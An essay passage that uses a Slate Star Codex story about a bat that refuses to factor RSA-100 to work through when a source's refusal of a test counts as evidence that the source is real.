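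In Slate Star Codex's story, the narrator argues that if the beings factor his number, many more people will take them seriously and there will be more universal love. The bat replies with a story about a driver who has sat in his car so long that he has forgotten he can leave it. He asks a sage which buttons on the dashboard will get him out. The sage tells him to stop thinking about buttons and get out, but the driver calls him a moron and drives away. To the bat, asking for prime factors is like looking for the right button. The narrator says that he can't get out until the bat factors the number, and the bat won't factor it until he gets out.

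This is a smaller loss than he thinks. His number, RSA-100, is one of the published challenge numbers that Gwern advises against using. Its factors have been public since 1991, so he would have proved little by bringing them back.

With a better number, the strength of a refusal as evidence would depend on how often real and imaginary beings would each refuse. A being that exists only in the narrator's mind can't factor the number, so it will practically always refuse, change the subject or get it wrong. Suppose imaginary beings would refuse outright 80% of the time and real ones 40% of the time. A refusal then halves the odds that the beings are real. If real beings would refuse as often as imaginary ones, a refusal is no evidence either way. A believer can treat a refusal as a sign of wisdom only if wise beings would refuse more often than imaginary ones.

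Genuine sources sometimes have reasons to refuse a test. An informer may decline to prove what she knows because the proof would reveal who told her. A being that could factor any large number could break much of the world's encryption, and might not want to reveal that ability. Or it may object to being tested at all. In Matthew's Gospel, the devil dares Jesus to prove who he is by jumping from the top of the temple, and Jesus answers with a line from Deuteronomy against putting God to the test. But God gave Gideon both of the signs he asked for with his fleece.

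A fraud can give the same reasons for refusing a test, so hearing such a reason shouldn't make anybody trust the source more. A source with a real objection to one test can often suggest another. For example, the informer could reveal something that a dozen people know, which would protect the person who told her. The bat only promises that the narrator will understand once he is out of the car, and he would then have to rely on how convincing that experience felt.

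The narrator can still consider the message apart from the beings who gave it. He can try to be more loving and see whether his life goes better, whether or not the bat was real. The man who hears a voice telling him to sell his house and give the money to a stranger is in a harder position, because he has no reason to do it unless the voice knows something he doesn't. If the voice also refuses every test, he should keep the house.
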